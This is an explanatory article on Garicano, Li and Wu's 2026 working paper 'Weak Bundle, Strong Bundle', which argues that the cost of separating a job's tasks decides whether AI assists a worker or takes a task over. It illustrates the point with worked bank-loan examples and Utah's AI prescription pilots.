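# Weak and strong bundles: Garicano, Li and Wu's theory of how AI changes jobs

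## The paper and the question it answers

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (2026) is an economics working paper by Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics and Jin Li and Yanhui Wu of the University of Hong Kong. They start from the common view in labour economics that a job is a collection of tasks, and ask what happens to occupations once artificial intelligence can do some of those tasks. Their answer depends on something many forecasts leave out, the cost of taking a task away from the person who does the rest of the job. AI can take the task and leave a narrower job behind when that cost is low, but when it is high, AI helps with the task and the person goes on doing the whole job.

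All three work in organisational economics, the study of why firms and jobs are organised as they are. In an earlier study, Garicano and Paul Heaton of the RAND Corporation looked at US police departments that adopted crime-mapping technology in the 1990s and 2000s. As Owens recounts in *Take the messy job* (2026), departments that only installed the computers saw no improvement in crime rates or in the number of crimes they cleared. The gains came only where chiefs also changed how they deployed officers and held commanders to account for results. The new paper similarly argues that AI's effect on work depends on how people have divided the work up.

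The paper has gone through at least two versions. Garicano (2026) posted an abstract on his own web page in March, and the trade press wrote about the paper that month. In May it became Discussion Paper 21453 of the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a European network of economists. The abstract changed between the two versions in ways that matter to anyone who quotes it. In March, Garicano and colleagues wrote without qualification that AI narrows weak-bundle jobs, "leading to the standard task-substitution channel". In May they added that this happens "once product demand is sufficiently inelastic", meaning once a lower price brings in few extra sales. They also changed the last line, which had said that bundling protects "the labor share", a phrase economists often use for the share of a country's income that goes to workers. They now write that bundling protects workers' share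 of the revenue from what they help to produce, a narrower claim that is easier to defend.

The paper is theoretical, not a statistical study of jobs that AI has already changed. It models a job with two tasks, in which AI can either assist the worker with one task inside the job or supply that task by itself while a human supplies the other. The model shows what follows from its assumptions, but it cannot predict how many bookkeepers there will be in 2030.

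### Task exposure

Garicano, Li and Wu criticise an approach that uses *task exposure* to predict how AI will affect an occupation. A researcher splits the occupation into tasks and judges whether AI can do each one or speed it up. Task exposure is the share of tasks for which the answer is yes. This share describes only what the technology can do. It becomes a forecast when somebody reads a high share as a sign that the occupation will lose jobs or pay.

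The best-known score of exposure to language models comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and colleagues. They had human raters and GPT-4 judge whether access to a language model would at least halve the time a person needs for each task in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, with no loss of quality. A task that takes an hour by hand and 25 minutes with a chatbot counts as exposed. They gave a separate label to tasks where the saving would require further software built on top of the model.

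Suppose an occupation has ten tasks. A chatbot alone could halve the time needed for three of them, a chatbot with extra software could do the same for another four, and neither could do so for the last three. The narrow score counts only the first three tasks and is 30%. The broad score also counts the four that need extra software and is 70%. A middle score gives those four half weight and is 50%. Eloundou and her co-authors used scores of this kind to estimate that around 80% of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and around 19% at least half.

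Those numbers were widely repeated, often without the caveats. The authors offered exposure as a measure of potential and did not predict when firms would adopt the technology. They also said openly that it does not separate AI that helps workers from AI that displaces them. They asked how fast a human could do the task *with* the tool, which assumes that a person is still doing it. To conclude that a job will be lost, one has to assume that the employer will use the time saved to cut staff, and nothing in the score supports that.

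People add it anyway. In *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, a November 2026 feature in Chicago Booth Review, Matt Robinson writes that job-loss forecasts "move quickly from technical capability to labor-market outcome". Garicano gives an older example in *The task is not the job*, an essay that explains the paper's idea to general readers. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% chance of losing their work to automation. (Their score is related to the exposure score but rates whole occupations, not tasks. Readers used it in the same way.) A decade later the United States still had 1.6 million accountants and auditors.

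Other economists also distrust the inference. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, points out that even full automation of a task can lead to more hiring and higher wages, or to layoffs, depending partly on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* notes that two occupations with the same average exposure can be quite different, because the exposed work may be concentrated in a few tasks or spread across all of them. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, told his students that research and theory on AI have so far stayed at the level of the worker and the task. His slides *LAIbor Economics* (2026) include the line "We know almost nothing about this so far" on whether adopting AI requires organisations to change. Garicano, Li and Wu address roughly this gap.

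### From tasks to bundles

Garicano's favourite example, according to Owens, is the bank relationship manager who looks after small-business clients. Suppose a bakery wants a loan for a second shop. The manager goes through the bakery's finances and then meets the owner. Each of these is a *task*. The bank pays her one salary for both, and the set of tasks that one worker performs for one wage is a *bundle*.

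If everything useful in the bakery's accounts fit on a single page, and any colleague could take that page into the meeting with nothing lost, AI could write the page and the bank could give the meeting to someone who has never read a balance sheet. This is a *weak bundle*, in which the tasks can be separated with little loss and the human is left with a narrower job.

Garicano thinks the real job is different because the research feeds directly into the conversation, and the analytical part "cannot just be peeled off and done by somebody else". For example, a manager who finds an odd figure in the accounts asks the owner about it, then goes back to the accounts with the answer. A bundle is *strong* if the two tasks have to stay with one person for the work to go well. AI can still do much of the reading, but the manager supplies the whole service to the client. The *unbundling cost* is what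 the bank would lose or spend by splitting the work.

AI reads the accounts equally well in both versions of the story, so the two jobs would get the same exposure score, but the manager's prospects are quite different.

Truck driving, by contrast, is hardly a bundle of tasks. Other people load the truck and set the route, which leaves the driver with what Garicano calls "as close to a single task clean job as you can get". Bundling doesn't protect a one-task job, and he thinks truck drivers are protected mostly by regulation.

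Put in order, the argument against exposure as a forecast runs like this:

1. Employers hire people for jobs and pay a wage for the job. As the abstract has it, "labor markets price jobs, not tasks".
2. A job is a bundle of tasks.
3. Taking a task out of the bundle and giving it to someone or something else has a cost.
4. That cost helps decide whether AI takes the task over or assists the person who does it, and through this it affects employment and pay.

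Probably nobody in this debate disputes that jobs consist of several tasks, since exposure scores could not exist otherwise. The claim about prices is more open to argument, because some tasks do have their own prices. Agencies buy translation by the word and transcription by the minute. But buyers have already found a cheap way to separate these tasks from other work, so these cases look more like examples of weak bundles than counterexamples.

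The idea that separation is costly has a long history. In 1937 Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when everyone could contract with everyone else, and answered that arranging everything through the market is expensive. Coy, in *May Your Job Be Messy*, says Garicano, Li and Wu take Coase's theory down one level, from the company to the job. They also draw on Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, who argued in 1992 that the cost of coordinating specialists limits how finely people divide their work. Garicano likes to illustrate this with an extreme example, a historian who studies only 13 May 1775 and would spend her career in meetings with the experts on 12 and 14 May. Such costs keep different kinds of tasks with one person, and CIO's *AI threatens jobs that can be ‘unbundled’* (2026) lists some that matter in ordinary offices, such as the need for one person to be liable for all of the work.

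The theory depends most on its last step, that the cost of separating a job's tasks helps determine what AI does to the job. Garicano, Li and Wu write that AI's effect depends "not just" on which tasks it can perform, so exposure still matters. If AI can do none of a job's tasks, the cost of separating them makes no difference. The argument also doesn't assume that AI is weak. Garicano wrote his essay in answer to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has said that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Garicano replies, "Assume for a moment they are right about the technology", and asks whether the jobs would then disappear.

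The theory lacks a numerical measure of bundle strength. Anyone can download an exposure score, however crude, for nearly every occupation in the United States, but deciding whether a bundle is weak or strong still takes a close look at the particular job. In a July 2026 talk, summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano acknowledged that good research on which bundles will survive is missing.

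### Two misreadings

Garicano, Li and Wu do not expect AI to break up every job, though the paper's subtitle, "How AI Redraws Job Boundaries", and Garicano's own talks can suggest that they do. In a July talk, he said that the real threat to workers is unbundling, not automation, and that if coordination costs fall, AI will do more of the tasks and leave only shells of jobs. Coy, who watched the talk, added that coordinating with an AI collaborator costs next to nothing.

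The paper predicts that AI will break up jobs only in weak-bundle occupations. In strong-bundle occupations, the authors write, tasks "are not independently reallocable", and AI improves the work without removing the human. The July remarks raise a fair question about how long a strong bundle stays strong, since an occupation that is costly to split today might become cheap to split if AI lowers coordination costs. Some jobs would then move from strong to weak bundles, but not necessarily all.

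Garicano, Li and Wu expect machines to replace workers in weak bundles once demand is inelastic enough. The opposite misreading, that AI destroys no jobs, overlooks this, and it is probably the more common one because the theory usually reaches the public as good news. In Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, the economist Noah Smith explains the demand condition: up to a point, cheaper output attracts new buyers and there is plenty of work, but past that point firms make the same amount with fewer people. Smith also reads the paper as saying that employment in strong-bundle work holds up until AI becomes extremely capable. If he is right, a strong bundle protects jobs for a while, possibly a long while, but not permanently.

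AI can also lower the pay of workers who keep their jobs. When it takes over one of a job's two tasks, the people who used to do both move into the remaining task. Owens reports from the working paper that this extra supply of labour pushes down the task's price.

### The book

In June 2026 the authors published *Messy Jobs* (2026), a book for general readers that grew out of the same work. It uses looser terms than the paper. A "clean" job consists of a single task whose result is easy to check, and a "messy" one combines judgment, coordination, accountability, tacit knowledge and human relationships. Garicano's advice to young people at the Hong Kong launch was "Take the messy job," according to CAMO (2026), the research centre that Li directs.

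The book also goes beyond the two-task model. While it was still forthcoming, Garicano wrote that "bundling understates the case" and argued that firms need people with the authority to settle conflicts and to take the blame when a decision goes wrong. The model does not include this argument about institutions. His forecast that AI will not bring mass unemployment to rich countries relies on it, and also on a guess about where people will spend their money as AI makes other things cheap, so one could accept everything in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* and still think the forecast is wrong.

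## What makes tasks hard to separate

Jobs contain several tasks because dividing work up has a cost as well as a benefit. Adam Smith described the benefit: a person who does one thing all day gets very good at it. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, set the cost against it. (The paper first appeared in 1992.) In their model, making a product takes a long list of tasks, and a team of *n* people splits the list equally, so a bigger team means narrower jobs. What each person adds, after costs, is

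*B*(*H*, *n*) − *C*(*n*)

*B* is output per person, *H* is the general knowledge available, and *C* is each person's share of the cost of coordinating the team. Both *B* and *C* rise with *n*. The team should grow until the gain from one more specialist equals the extra coordination cost.

A made-up example shows how coordination losses affect the number of tasks in a job. Suppose a person working alone produces 100 units, output per person grows with the square root of the team's size, and each extra colleague reduces every member's output by 10 units through meetings, mistakes and delay. Output per person is then highest in a team of 25. If the loss per colleague doubles to 20 units, the best team size falls to six, and each job covers about four times as many tasks.

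Becker and Murphy use paediatricians as an example. Paediatricians would learn more about a childhood disease if they specialised in it, but most don't, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several specialists to find out. Liver disease and cancer are exceptions because treating them takes so much knowledge. In this model, more knowledge generally leads to narrower jobs. Becker and Murphy estimate that at most 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% in the United States when they wrote.

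Broad jobs also waste skill when they combine demanding and simple tasks. An employer whose surgeon fills in forms is paying for surgical skill during hours that don't need it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a more recent model of automation, weighs this waste against the time people lose when they hand work to each other. In one of its examples, which has three tasks, three separate jobs are cheapest if hand-offs take no time. Once hand-offs take time, giving two of the tasks to one person is cheaper. So employers would save money by splitting a bundle unless something, such as hand-off time, made splitting it more expensive.

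In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) argued that using the market is expensive because the buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each piece of work. An employment contract replaces these with a single agreement, in which the worker follows the employer's directions within certain limits. The employer can decide the details later, which is useful when nobody yet knows what the work will be. This explains why a bank has employees, but not why the same employee reads the accounts and meets the client, since the bank could hire one person for each task. Explaining that requires Becker and Murphy's coordination costs, which arise between colleagues as well as between companies.

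Garicano names three things that raise these costs and so make a bundle stronger: unpredictable demand, spillovers from one task to another, and the difficulty of measuring who contributed what. The list varies between sources. In Markus' Academy's summary of his July talk, the need to synchronise actions replaces unpredictable demand, while CIO's March coverage of the working paper lists shared context instead. The three are probably best read as common reasons why tasks are hard to separate rather than a complete list.

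### Unpredictable demand

Companies often can't tell in advance what each customer needs, so they can't send every request to the right person or machine. Garicano gives the example of a customer who calls about a bug but turns out to have a much harder problem with their account.

Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu spent time at a leading customer-service firm in Hangzhou that has used its own specialised AI model for two years. The firm still relies on human agents to notice what a customer isn't saying and to keep exchanges from ending up on social media. A senior manager told Wu that separating this delicate work from the routine work would take "frequent switches between the AI and human modes", and that coordinating them would cost too much. This is one manager's judgement, and Garicano gives no figures for the cost or for how many agents the firm has kept.

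The obvious way around the problem is to route requests better, as companies have always done to some extent with people. Ide and Talamàs (2024), for example, model firms in which less knowledgeable workers solve routine problems and more knowledgeable ones help with the exceptions, and AI can fill either role.

Suppose a firm gets 100 requests a day and a human agent needs ten minutes for each, or 1,000 minutes in total. If AI answers first and passes on 30 of them, the agent needs 15 minutes for each of those because she has to catch up on the conversation. Human time falls to 450 minutes, a saving of 550. The split would save time as long as the AI passed on fewer than two thirds of all requests, so a single hand-over per request is unlikely to explain why separation isn't worthwhile in Hangzhou. The conversation would have to move back and forth several times, as the manager's remark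 suggests, or the AI would have to cause damage by failing to pass on delicate requests. If it misses two of those a day, the split stops being worthwhile once the damage from each miss exceeds the value of 275 minutes of an agent's time. The damage from one angry post that spreads widely could easily be greater than that.

Routing works well when the difficulty is visible at the start. In a Utah state pilot, the company Doctronic runs an AI that renews prescriptions, so the patient asks for a drug that a licensed provider has already prescribed. The system sends cases it is uncertain about to a doctor, according to IT Brief UK. But the Hangzhou agents are valuable because they notice trouble that the customer hasn't mentioned. To route those conversations correctly, the AI would already need one of the two skills the firm keeps people for. An AI with both skills could take the whole conversation,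 and the cost of splitting it would no longer matter.

A company can also make demand more predictable by narrowing its service. A second Utah pilot, run by Nolla Health, prescribes only topical acne treatments, only to adults, and never for severe acne. Patients outside those limits still need a doctor, but because of them few unexpected cases will reach the company's AI. Companies therefore have some control over how unpredictable demand is, and unpredictability protects workers least where customers will accept a narrower service for a lower price.

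### Spillovers between tasks

Some tasks are hard to separate because doing one makes a person better at the other. Garicano mentions the radiologist, who reads a scan better after talking to the patient. He also describes the head of engineering at a manufacturing plant in a letter of career advice that Marginal Revolution excerpted. She decides whom to hire, which machines to buy and where to put them, and she negotiates all of this with the workers and her superiors. Presumably she chooses machines better because she has heard the workers' complaints about the previous ones.

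A worker can carry information about the case at hand from one task to the next, such as what the patient said this morning. They can also carry over skill that builds up over years. Serôdio, in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs*, lists this build-up of skill as a separate mechanism, learning within the job, and points out that splitting the tasks destroys it.

Shared records can carry much of the information. If the doctor who saw the patient writes down everything relevant, whoever reads the scan can use those notes without having seen the patient. AI may make such notes easier to write and more complete. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that AI can change how tasks are grouped into jobs without automating any of them, only by reducing the loss of context. He also finds that automation splits a job when the machine has standardised interfaces,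 but can widen a job when running the machine requires context that the worker has.

How much a record helps depends on what information people would have used without it. In May 2026, Utah officials considered whether Doctronic's AI should have to see a patient's existing health record before renewing a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the advantages of the record with the information that American clinicians routinely have when they make the same decision. The theory calls for the same comparison. A doctor who remembers the patient and asks about side effects uses information that the AI may lack. If she instead handles requests from strangers between appointments, separating renewals from her other work loses hardly any spillover.

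Records are much less useful for building skill. A doctor can read a thousand well-kept files and still not learn what she would have learned by treating the patients. This loss may take years to show and, since workers change jobs, may fall on a different employer from the one who split the tasks. A manager comparing this year's costs could therefore split a bundle that would have been worth keeping. Lost learning is a real drawback of separating tasks, but it probably does little to protect the worker's job unless her employer expects her to stay.

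### Joint output and liability

In 1972 Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described two men lifting cargo into a truck. Weighing the load doesn't show how hard each man lifted. When people produce something together, it is therefore hard to reward good work or find out who was careless.

Garicano applies this to AI. If AI drafts a document, a human signs it and the result goes wrong, it may be unclear who is legally responsible. Banks, regulators and clients want someone to blame, and giving the whole job to one person provides that. Alchian and Demsetz proposed a different remedy, a monitor who watches the team and keeps whatever is left after paying everyone. Their argument explains why teams have bosses, and a boss can answer for work she didn't do herself. So perhaps one person could sign off the work of many AI systems, which would make accountability a separate task.

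A doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible if it harms the patient, so the law ties the decision to the doctor. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), however, describes a programme that has allowed Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions since January 2026. It covers 192 drugs for conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. The state calls it the country's first approved programme in which an AI system legally takes part in renewal decisions. A doctor reviews the first 250 renewals in each category of drug. After that, Fortune (2026) reports, the AI works independently and the company checks a random 10%. Doctronic also has a malpractice policy that covers the AI.

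Nolla's pilot goes a step further, because its AI issues first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) sets out the three stages:

| Stage | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| Next stage, covering 500 patients | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
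| Final stage | Reviews a sample once a week |

The AI can choose only from treatments the programme has approved in advance. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

Over these stages, the doctor goes from making or confirming every decision to checking whether the system as a whole works. With a 10% sample, a doctor who can review 50 renewals a day covers 500, but she won't see most individual mistakes. Doctronic says its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, which leaves eight disagreements in every 1,000 renewals, some of which may be the clinician's mistake. A random tenth of those renewals would include, on average, fewer than one of the eight. Sampling can reveal a rising error rate, but it can't protect the particular patient who got the wrong drug.

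This suggests that accountability can become a separate task when decisions are numerous and similar and an insurer is willing to cover the harms, because a reviewer can then use past cases to judge the next one. The head of engineering who rebuilds a factory once every ten years doesn't make such a series of decisions, and nobody could vouch for her plan by checking a tenth of it.

Utah has partly loosened the legal tie. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry. Doctronic's agreement runs for 12 months, and Nolla's pilot ends in October 2027. The state cannot waive federal law, as the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology. She asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device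 that needs federal review, and whether an AI may prescribe at all.

Doctors have objected as well. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter about the Doctronic pilot. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that supports the letter, describes it as a call to suspend AI renewals until further review. The American College of Physicians says accountability and liability remain unresolved. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says of harm to patients that "we will take the risk", but no court has tested what that means. The health-law scholar Michelle Mello told Marketplace, in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), that judges haven't worked out who is responsible, mostly because the question hasn't come before them yet.

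The pilots show that a government can loosen a legal tie between tasks within months, but not that a doctor's whole job is a weak bundle. Doctronic takes one task, the renewal, out of a doctor's care for a patient, and Nolla takes over some of the simplest patients entirely. Nolla hopes this will leave dermatologists more time for complex cases, including people at risk of skin cancer.

### Other things that protect a job

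The difficulty of a task doesn't determine whether it belongs to a strong bundle. A mathematical proof can be extremely hard to produce, but one person can hand over the whole problem and another can check the answer. Easy tasks can also be thoroughly mixed together, as in Garicano's example, reported by Coy, of a front-desk receptionist whose every visitor wants something different. She might still lose her job to a kiosk, because each request is simple enough for the machine. A machine that can do everything in a bundle can replace the worker without the bundle being split, so unpredictable demand protects her only if some requests are beyond the kiosk.

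Licensing can keep AI out of a task even when separating it would cost little, as when the law allows only doctors to prescribe. A similar law could protect a job with a single task, such as truck driving. If employers would quickly hand the task to AI once the law was repealed, then the law was protecting the job, not the difficulty of separating its tasks. Liability is harder to classify because it also comes from the law. But it makes splitting the work more expensive rather than forbidding it, since someone has to carry the risk, so it belongs among the costs of unbundling.

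Some customers simply want a human. People still watch grandmasters play chess although computers beat them easily, and we don't need a bundle to explain that. Garicano cites an experiment by Alex Imas and Graelin Mandel, who found that the extra amount people pay for an exclusive good falls by half when a machine made it. A business client who wants her bank manager to understand her accounts is different, because she may not care who or what does the analysis as long as the loan is right.

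Coase made similar distinctions about firms. He considered whether buyers might prefer goods made by firms, or a sales tax might favour work done inside one, but thought neither could be the main reason firms exist. Such other factors may matter more for jobs. A family doctor has a licence, difficult work, patients who want to see a person, and tasks that inform one another. If she still has her job in 2035, it will be hard to say how much of the reason is that her tasks are hard to separate.

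### Judging strength in advance

One objection is that the theory doesn't predict whether workers will keep their jobs after AI arrives, because a supporter can say the bundle was strong if they do and weak if they don't. Garicano's essay is open to this objection because his main examples, travel agents and accountants, are occupations whose recent history he already knew. A reader of his newsletter, Silicon Continent, raised a related problem, that average pay among the remaining travel agents could have risen just because the worst-paid left.

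Garicano and colleagues define a bundle's strength by its unbundling cost, which exists before anyone knows what will happen to the job, so the definition isn't circular. The theory becomes circular only when people infer the cost from the outcome, which is tempting while nobody has measured it. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), a study of an online labour marketplace, notes that direct evidence on how AI changes bundles within real projects is still limited.

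It should be possible to measure more accurately how hard tasks are to separate. The easiest check is whether people already divide the tasks among themselves. Long before AI, many companies had clerks keep the ledgers while accountants did the rest, so they knew they could afford this split. To measure spillovers, a company could run an experiment in which some employees do both tasks and others do only the second, working from a colleague's notes. The drop in quality would be a direct estimate of the loss from separating the tasks. The company could also use customer-service logs to measure how often a routine request turns into something else. An insurer's quote for covering the AI's mistakes puts a price on part of the liability problem before any job has disappeared.

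No estimate of the cost of separating a job's tasks would be final. In a comment on EIG's essay about exposure, a reader argued that how an organisation arranges its work determines where one task ends and the next begins. If so, two researchers could draw the lines differently and get different costs for the same job. The cost can also change over time. In Gans's model, standardised interfaces reorganise jobs in jumps, so a bundle that looked strong in last year's experiment could become easy to split when a new interface arrives. AI might also lower coordination costs generally.

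Still, in Utah the theory can be used to make a prediction before the results are known. Prescription renewal looks easy to separate on all three of Garicano's grounds: the patient asks for a known drug, a record can hold much of the relevant history, and an insurer has agreed to cover the AI. By his theory, the AI should be able to take over renewals with little loss. If the reviewing doctors kept finding patients whose condition had changed in ways that only a conversation would have revealed, that would count against the prediction.

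## When AI assists a worker and when it takes over a task

An employer may separate a job's tasks even when doing so is costly, if the saving is large enough. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* treats this as a choice between two ways of using AI. This account of the model relies on the paper's abstract and the authors' summaries.

In Garicano, Li and Wu's two-task model, AI either assists with one task while a worker does both, or does that task autonomously and leaves the other, the residual task, to a human. If AI assists, the job stays whole, but the worker has to spend time on both tasks. If AI is autonomous, the firm saves the human time on one task but incurs the unbundling cost.

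Whether AI is assisting or autonomous depends on who remains responsible for the whole job and has little to do with how much of the work the AI does. Monge (2026) describes a policy adviser who uses AI to prepare a brief for a minister in *Government is a messy job*. The AI may write 80% of the words, while the adviser cuts one paragraph and adds a sentence of political framing. The AI is still assisting her, because she decides what the minister reads and draws on what she knows about him. If the AI sent its brief straight to the minister and she only came in to discuss it, the AI would be autonomous and the discussion would be her residual task.

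### What the firm compares

The bank relationship manager from the earlier example spends an hour on each small-business loan, half of it on the accounts and half meeting the client. Her time costs the bank $40 an hour. These numbers are made up and do not come from the paper.

An AI that helps her with the accounts cuts the hour to 0.8 hours and costs $1 per loan. The loan then costs the bank

0.8 × $40 + $1 = $33

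An autonomous AI reads the accounts by itself for $4. The meeting still takes half an hour of somebody's time, or $20, and the bank also pays the unbundling cost, *h*. The loan then costs

$4 + $20 + *h* = $24 + *h*

So the bank splits the job if *h* is below $9.

The meeting costs $20 either way, so the comparison depends only on the cost of getting the accounts read. That cost is $13 with the assisted manager (18 minutes of her time plus $1) and $4 + *h* without her. Before any loss from the split, the autonomous AI therefore saves the bank $9 compared with the assisting AI. The saving is $16 compared with the $20 the bank used to pay for this work, but the bank could get $7 of that from the assisting AI.

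Suppose the colleague who takes the meeting spends 12 minutes studying the AI's summary, and that this time costs $8. Suppose one loan in 200 also goes wrong because nobody connected the accounts with what the owner said, and each such loan costs the bank $600. That adds an average of $3 per loan, so *h* is $11. Splitting the job would bring the cost of a loan to $35, and the bank is better off keeping the manager on both tasks.

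### What happens as AI improves

If the price of the autonomous AI falls from $4 to nothing while the assisting AI stays the same, the split costs $20 + *h* and the cut-off for *h* rises from $9 to $13. With *h* at $11, a loan now costs $31 if the bank splits the job and $33 if it doesn't. The bundle has changed from strong to weak, although its tasks are as hard to separate as before. "Cheap to separate" therefore means cheap compared with what the firm would save.

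The same language model can often power both kinds of AI, though, so a better model should also help the manager. The next table shows the results if it does, with the assisting AI still costing $1 per loan.

| Manager's time per loan with assisting AI | Cost per loan with assisting AI | Price of autonomous AI | The bank splits the job if *h* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 hours | $33 | $4 | $9 |
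| 0.8 hours | $33 | $0 | $13 |
| 0.7 hours | $29 | $0 | $9 |
| 0.6 hours | $25 | $0 | $5 |

If better assistance cuts the manager's time to 0.7 hours, the cut-off returns to $9 and her job stays whole. At 0.6 hours, the cut-off falls to $5. A bank with an unbundling cost of $7, which would have split the job at the start, would now do better to keep it together. So better AI can make a bundle stronger or weaker, depending on whether it improves more at assisting the worker or at taking over a task.

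Eventually both kinds of AI might cost almost nothing, and the manager would spend time on the accounts only to check the AI's work. If checking takes her six minutes, or $4, the bank splits the job only if *h*, the cost of having someone else go into the meeting without having seen the accounts, is below $4.

AI assistance doesn't always help workers. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) quotes researchers who gave radiologists AI predictions and found no improvement on average. The doctors often overrode the AI when it was confident and deferred to it when it was uncertain. If the bank's manager likewise gained nothing from her AI, a loan would cost $40 with her doing both tasks, and the bank would split the job at any unbundling cost below $16. A firm that can't get its staff to use AI well therefore has more reason to give the task to the AI, provided the AI is good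 enough by itself.

The unbundling cost can change too. If the AI learns to write a summary that the colleague can absorb in six minutes, *h* falls from $11 to $7. The bank would then split the job even at the original price of $4. This possibility is behind Garicano's warning in July that falling coordination costs could leave only shells of jobs.

A lower-paid person may also be able to do the residual task. In the example, whoever takes the meeting earns as much as the manager did. If the bank can find someone for $30 an hour who is just as good with clients but has never learned to read accounts, the half-hour meeting costs $15 instead of $20. With *h* unchanged, that raises the original cut-off from $9 to $14.

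This analysis assumes that the strength of a bundle is a matter of degree. Noahpinion interprets the paper as drawing a sharper distinction, in which the same person has to do every part of a strongly bundled job "or the job can't be done". *h* would then be effectively infinite, and the bank would never split the job, however cheap autonomous AI became. The abstract partly supports this reading by describing strong-bundle tasks as "not independently reallocable". But in his essay Garicano asks whether a task can be separated "at low cost", and his warning about coordination costs would make no sense if strong bundles could never weaken. The paper may well use the extreme case to keep the model simple. Differences of degree seem more plausible for real jobs, because firms can usually split the work if they accept a worse result.

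### The autonomy threshold

In his July talk, Garicano explained the change from assistance to replacement using what he calls the *autonomy threshold*. Markus' Academy defines it as the level of capability AI needs to do a task without a person and take that person's place. AI below the threshold complements people, and Garicano compares it to cruise control, which holds a car's speed while the driver watches the road. However good cruise control gets, the car still needs a driver, whereas an autonomous car can travel empty.

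The threshold is higher for messier work, and Garicano says work gets messier as tasks become bundled and jobs involve relationships. Coy writes that AI is already crossing the threshold for tasks such as writing a function in a well-specified program or drafting a routine contract clause, which a junior lawyer might do. It mostly hasn't crossed it for the work of nurses, store managers and factory managers, because the thinking in these jobs is mixed with physical and social work.

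The bank example can show why bundling would raise the threshold. Suppose that the autonomous AI is free but sometimes misreads the accounts, and that each misreading costs the bank $200. The assisted manager catches such mistakes, so a loan still costs $33 with her. If the unbundling cost is $5, the AI is worth using alone once it misreads fewer than 4% of the accounts. At $11, the error rate has to be below 1%, and above $13 even a perfect AI wouldn't be worth using alone. For the same task, the AI has to be more accurate when unbundling costs more.

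Whether AI can work alone depends on more than its ability. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, an earlier paper with a different model, Garicano (2025) asks whether a problem can be solved "without a human act", which could be a judgement, something physical, or just accepting responsibility. An AI could therefore be better than any human at a task and still not be autonomous. Garicano takes from Ide and Talamàs the distinction between AI that can work by itself and AI that serves only as a co-pilot.

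Monge points out that regulation and people's preferences also help set the threshold. His example is an official who processes benefit claims. Judging by the technology alone, AI could do the job without her, but the law requires a public official to answer for each decision. In Nolla's acne pilot in Utah, the AI starts to issue prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval at the 101st patient, even if it has become no better at treating acne.

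Rules can also be designed to keep the autonomy threshold high. In a 2025 interview with the research group Epoch AI, Garicano predicted that lawyers would get their bar association to make it illegal to sell a house without a lawyer's signature. Such a rule would protect the lawyer without making her bundle stronger, so the threshold depends on more than the strength of the bundle.

The word "autonomous" is also ambiguous. In the two-task model, autonomous AI does one task and a human does the other. When Garicano talked to Epoch AI about "the AI lawyer", he meant a machine that provides the whole service. Coy says that AI can take over a job all at once or, more often, one part after another. The unbundling cost protects workers only when AI takes over the job part by part.

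### Why a job can change suddenly

Garicano told Epoch AI that while AI needs supervision, "the bottleneck is the human". A lawyer with an AI assistant works somewhat faster, but her output is still limited by her working hours. Once the AI can work without her, output no longer depends on those hours, and he expects "a discrete jump". In his example, a chatbot suggests answers to customer-support agents, which helps junior agents do their jobs better. The suggestions keep improving until the company can send them straight to the customer, and the agents who had been getting better lose their jobs.

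Something similar could happen to the bank's manager. Suppose her unbundling cost is $11, and the free autonomous AI misreads 6% of accounts in the first year, with the error rate halving every year after that. Each misreading again costs $200, and a loan costs $33 if she does both tasks with assistance.

| Year | Error rate | Cost per loan if the bank splits the job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | $43.00 |
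| 2 | 3% | $37.00 |
| 3 | 1.5% | $34.00 |
| 4 | 0.75% | $32.50 |

For three years the bank has no reason to change the manager's job. In the fourth year it does, and the time she spends on accounts falls from 18 minutes per loan to zero, even though the AI's error rate falls by less that year than in either of the two years before. Someone who looked only at the manager's work in year three would correctly conclude that AI had only helped her, but that conclusion would be a poor guide to year four.

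The bank gains only 50 cents per loan from a change that removes half of the manager's job. At the cut-off it would gain nothing, because the two arrangements cost the same there. Such small gains may delay the change. A bank that makes 10,000 such loans a year would save $5,000, so it would probably wait if rewriting its procedures and retraining its staff cost $50,000. Even a perfect AI would save it only $20,000 a year. The delay protects workers for a while but doesn't make the bundle any stronger.

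One job can change suddenly without the whole occupation changing suddenly. Banks differ in their clients, software and staff, so their unbundling costs differ too. Suppose these costs are spread evenly between $0 and $20. When the price of autonomous AI falls from $4 to zero, with assistance unchanged, the cut-off rises from $9 to $13, and the share of banks that split the job rises from 45% to 65%. If the price falls gradually, so does the number of banks that keep the job whole, even though each affected manager's job may change suddenly.

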